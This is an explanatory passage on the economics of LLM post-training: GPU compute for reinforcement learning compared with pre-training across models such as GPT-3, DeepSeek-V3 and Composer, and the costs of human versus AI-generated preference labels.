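Software that spreads a GRPO group's responses across GPUs may waste computation by processing the same prompt many times. Wei and colleagues found that this repetition took about 22% of GPU time in one setup with four responses per prompt. Their system processes each prompt once and releases idle GPUs, which cut costs by up to 45%.

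The simplest remedy is to lower the length limit, but this can reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues stopped responses at 1,024 tokens and used the frozen value model to score the unfinished text, fewer than 1% of responses finished. The model being trained got better at solving training problems within the limit, but its accuracy on test problems with a normal limit fell from 49% to 39%.

### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

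In 2022, OpenAI measured the compute used for its training in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. Pre-training the largest GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Fine-tuning it on demonstrations took 4.9, and reinforcement learning with the preference model took 60. Together, these two later stages used 1.8% as much compute as pre-training.

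Post-training's share of training compute has stayed small for some models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), all post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.2%. That post-training drew on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the figure presumably excludes the GPU-hours used to train them.

Training on automatically checked answers has increased the share of compute spent on post-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, equal to 3.75% of its pre-training compute, and notes that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek's post-training of V3.2 cost more than 10% as much as its pre-training. It used automatic checks for reasoning and agent tasks,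 and rubrics for general tasks.

The share can be much higher for developers who start from someone else's pre-trained model. For *CantoneseLLM v2*, reinforcement learning with automatic checks took 1,697 GPU-hours, five times as many as continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization combined. Failed attempts took another 775. But *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists only 763 GPU-hours for the final reinforcement learning run, compared with about 17,205 for supervised fine-tuning. These figures exclude discarded runs.

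The highest published share comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor attributes 85% of the total compute to its own additional training and reinforcement learning. It does not give a separate figure for reinforcement learning for either model.

Post-training's share of computing also depends on the unit of measurement. Post-training for *EngGPT2* (2026), a European open model, took 4,000 of about 250,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6%. Its share of operations was only 0.6%, because the GPUs ran at well below 10% of their maximum speed during post-training. The research group Epoch AI assumes that GPUs run at 5% to 20% of maximum speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pre-training. The same number of operations could therefore easily take twice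 as many GPU-hours in reinforcement learning as in pre-training.

None of the figures from 2025 and 2026 isolates training on preference scores, but a rough calculation suggests that it still takes little compute. Suppose a developer takes 100,000 prompts and has the target model write eight responses of 1,000 tokens to each, at $14PT$ operations per response. Pre-training the same model on 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V3, takes about 8,000 times as many operations. Even if reinforcement learning used the GPUs five times less efficiently, it would add less than 0.1% to the GPU time. Long reasoning, many more training steps and multi-step tasks explain the high recent shares far better than preference scores do.

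### The price of human labels

Human comparisons can easily cost more than the computing that uses them. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data company at about $500,000, with the data delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumes, that would pay for 250,000 GPU-hours, about as many as EngGPT2's entire training used. Li and colleagues' 300-step PPO run would cost less than $800 at that price.

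If such a contract bought 100,000 comparisons, each would cost $5. At that price, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat would cost $7 million, although real prices vary with the difficulty of the task. Experts in mathematics or coding are scarce, and Lambert says buyers have to book them weeks ahead.

Much of the data that developers buy goes unused. The first batches often contain mistakes while the developer and the data company are still refining the instructions, and Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model. Developers also need their training and testing software ready when the labels arrive, so they can tell the data company what to change before the contract ends.

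The labels also go out of date as the target model changes. Lambert considers comparisons most useful when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, so developers who want the best data have to keep paying for new comparisons. Demonstrations don't have this problem, because they show a good answer regardless of what the model currently writes.

Disagreement between labellers further raises the cost of reliable data. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and to save money OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons. If every pair has a correct answer and labellers make independent mistakes, 73% agreement means each labeller is right about 84% of the time. A majority vote of three would be right about 93% of the time but cost three times as much.

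For training, that money is usually better spent on labeling more pairs. Under the same assumptions, a single label conveys about 0.36 bits of information, so three labels on different pairs convey about 1.1 bits, while a majority vote of three labels on one pair conveys about 0.64. Repeated labels make more sense for test data, where developers need to know whether each answer is right. Some disagreement also reflects real differences in taste, which a majority vote would hide.

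### Labels written by AI models

Lambert says that many teams new to RLHF avoid these costs by using AI models' judgments or a preference model that someone else has released. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how those companies divide their data between human and AI labels.

Labels from a model can cost far less than labels from people. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters reads a prompt and two responses, 2,000 tokens in all, and gives a one-word verdict. This takes about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations, or roughly five seconds on an A100 running at a fifth of its maximum speed. At $2 per hour, each label costs about a quarter of a cent, and 100,000 labels cost about $260. A model that reasons at length before answering might cost many times more and still be far cheaper than people.

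AI labels also solve the problem of outdated comparisons, because a judge can label the target model's latest responses within minutes. The judge can also score them directly during reinforcement learning, with no separate preference model. Besta and colleagues call this direct reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The judge then has to run at every training step, so a large judge slows down every step.

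Automatic checks take even less computing time. In the first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, checking answers took about 11 seconds in total over 150 training steps. But someone has to supply a correct answer or a set of tests for each prompt, so part of the labelling work moves to preparing the prompts. Lambert notes that writing prompts and solving very hard tasks are now the main uses of human data besides comparisons.

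Developers still need some human labels even when AI labels are cheap. If an AI judge favours long answers, that bias will affect its labels across all 100,000 comparisons, and running the same judge again won't reveal it. Developers can find such errors by having people label a small sample. At $5 per label, three labels on each of 1,000 comparisons would cost $15,000, which is far more than the AI labels cost but only 3% of a $500,000 contract.
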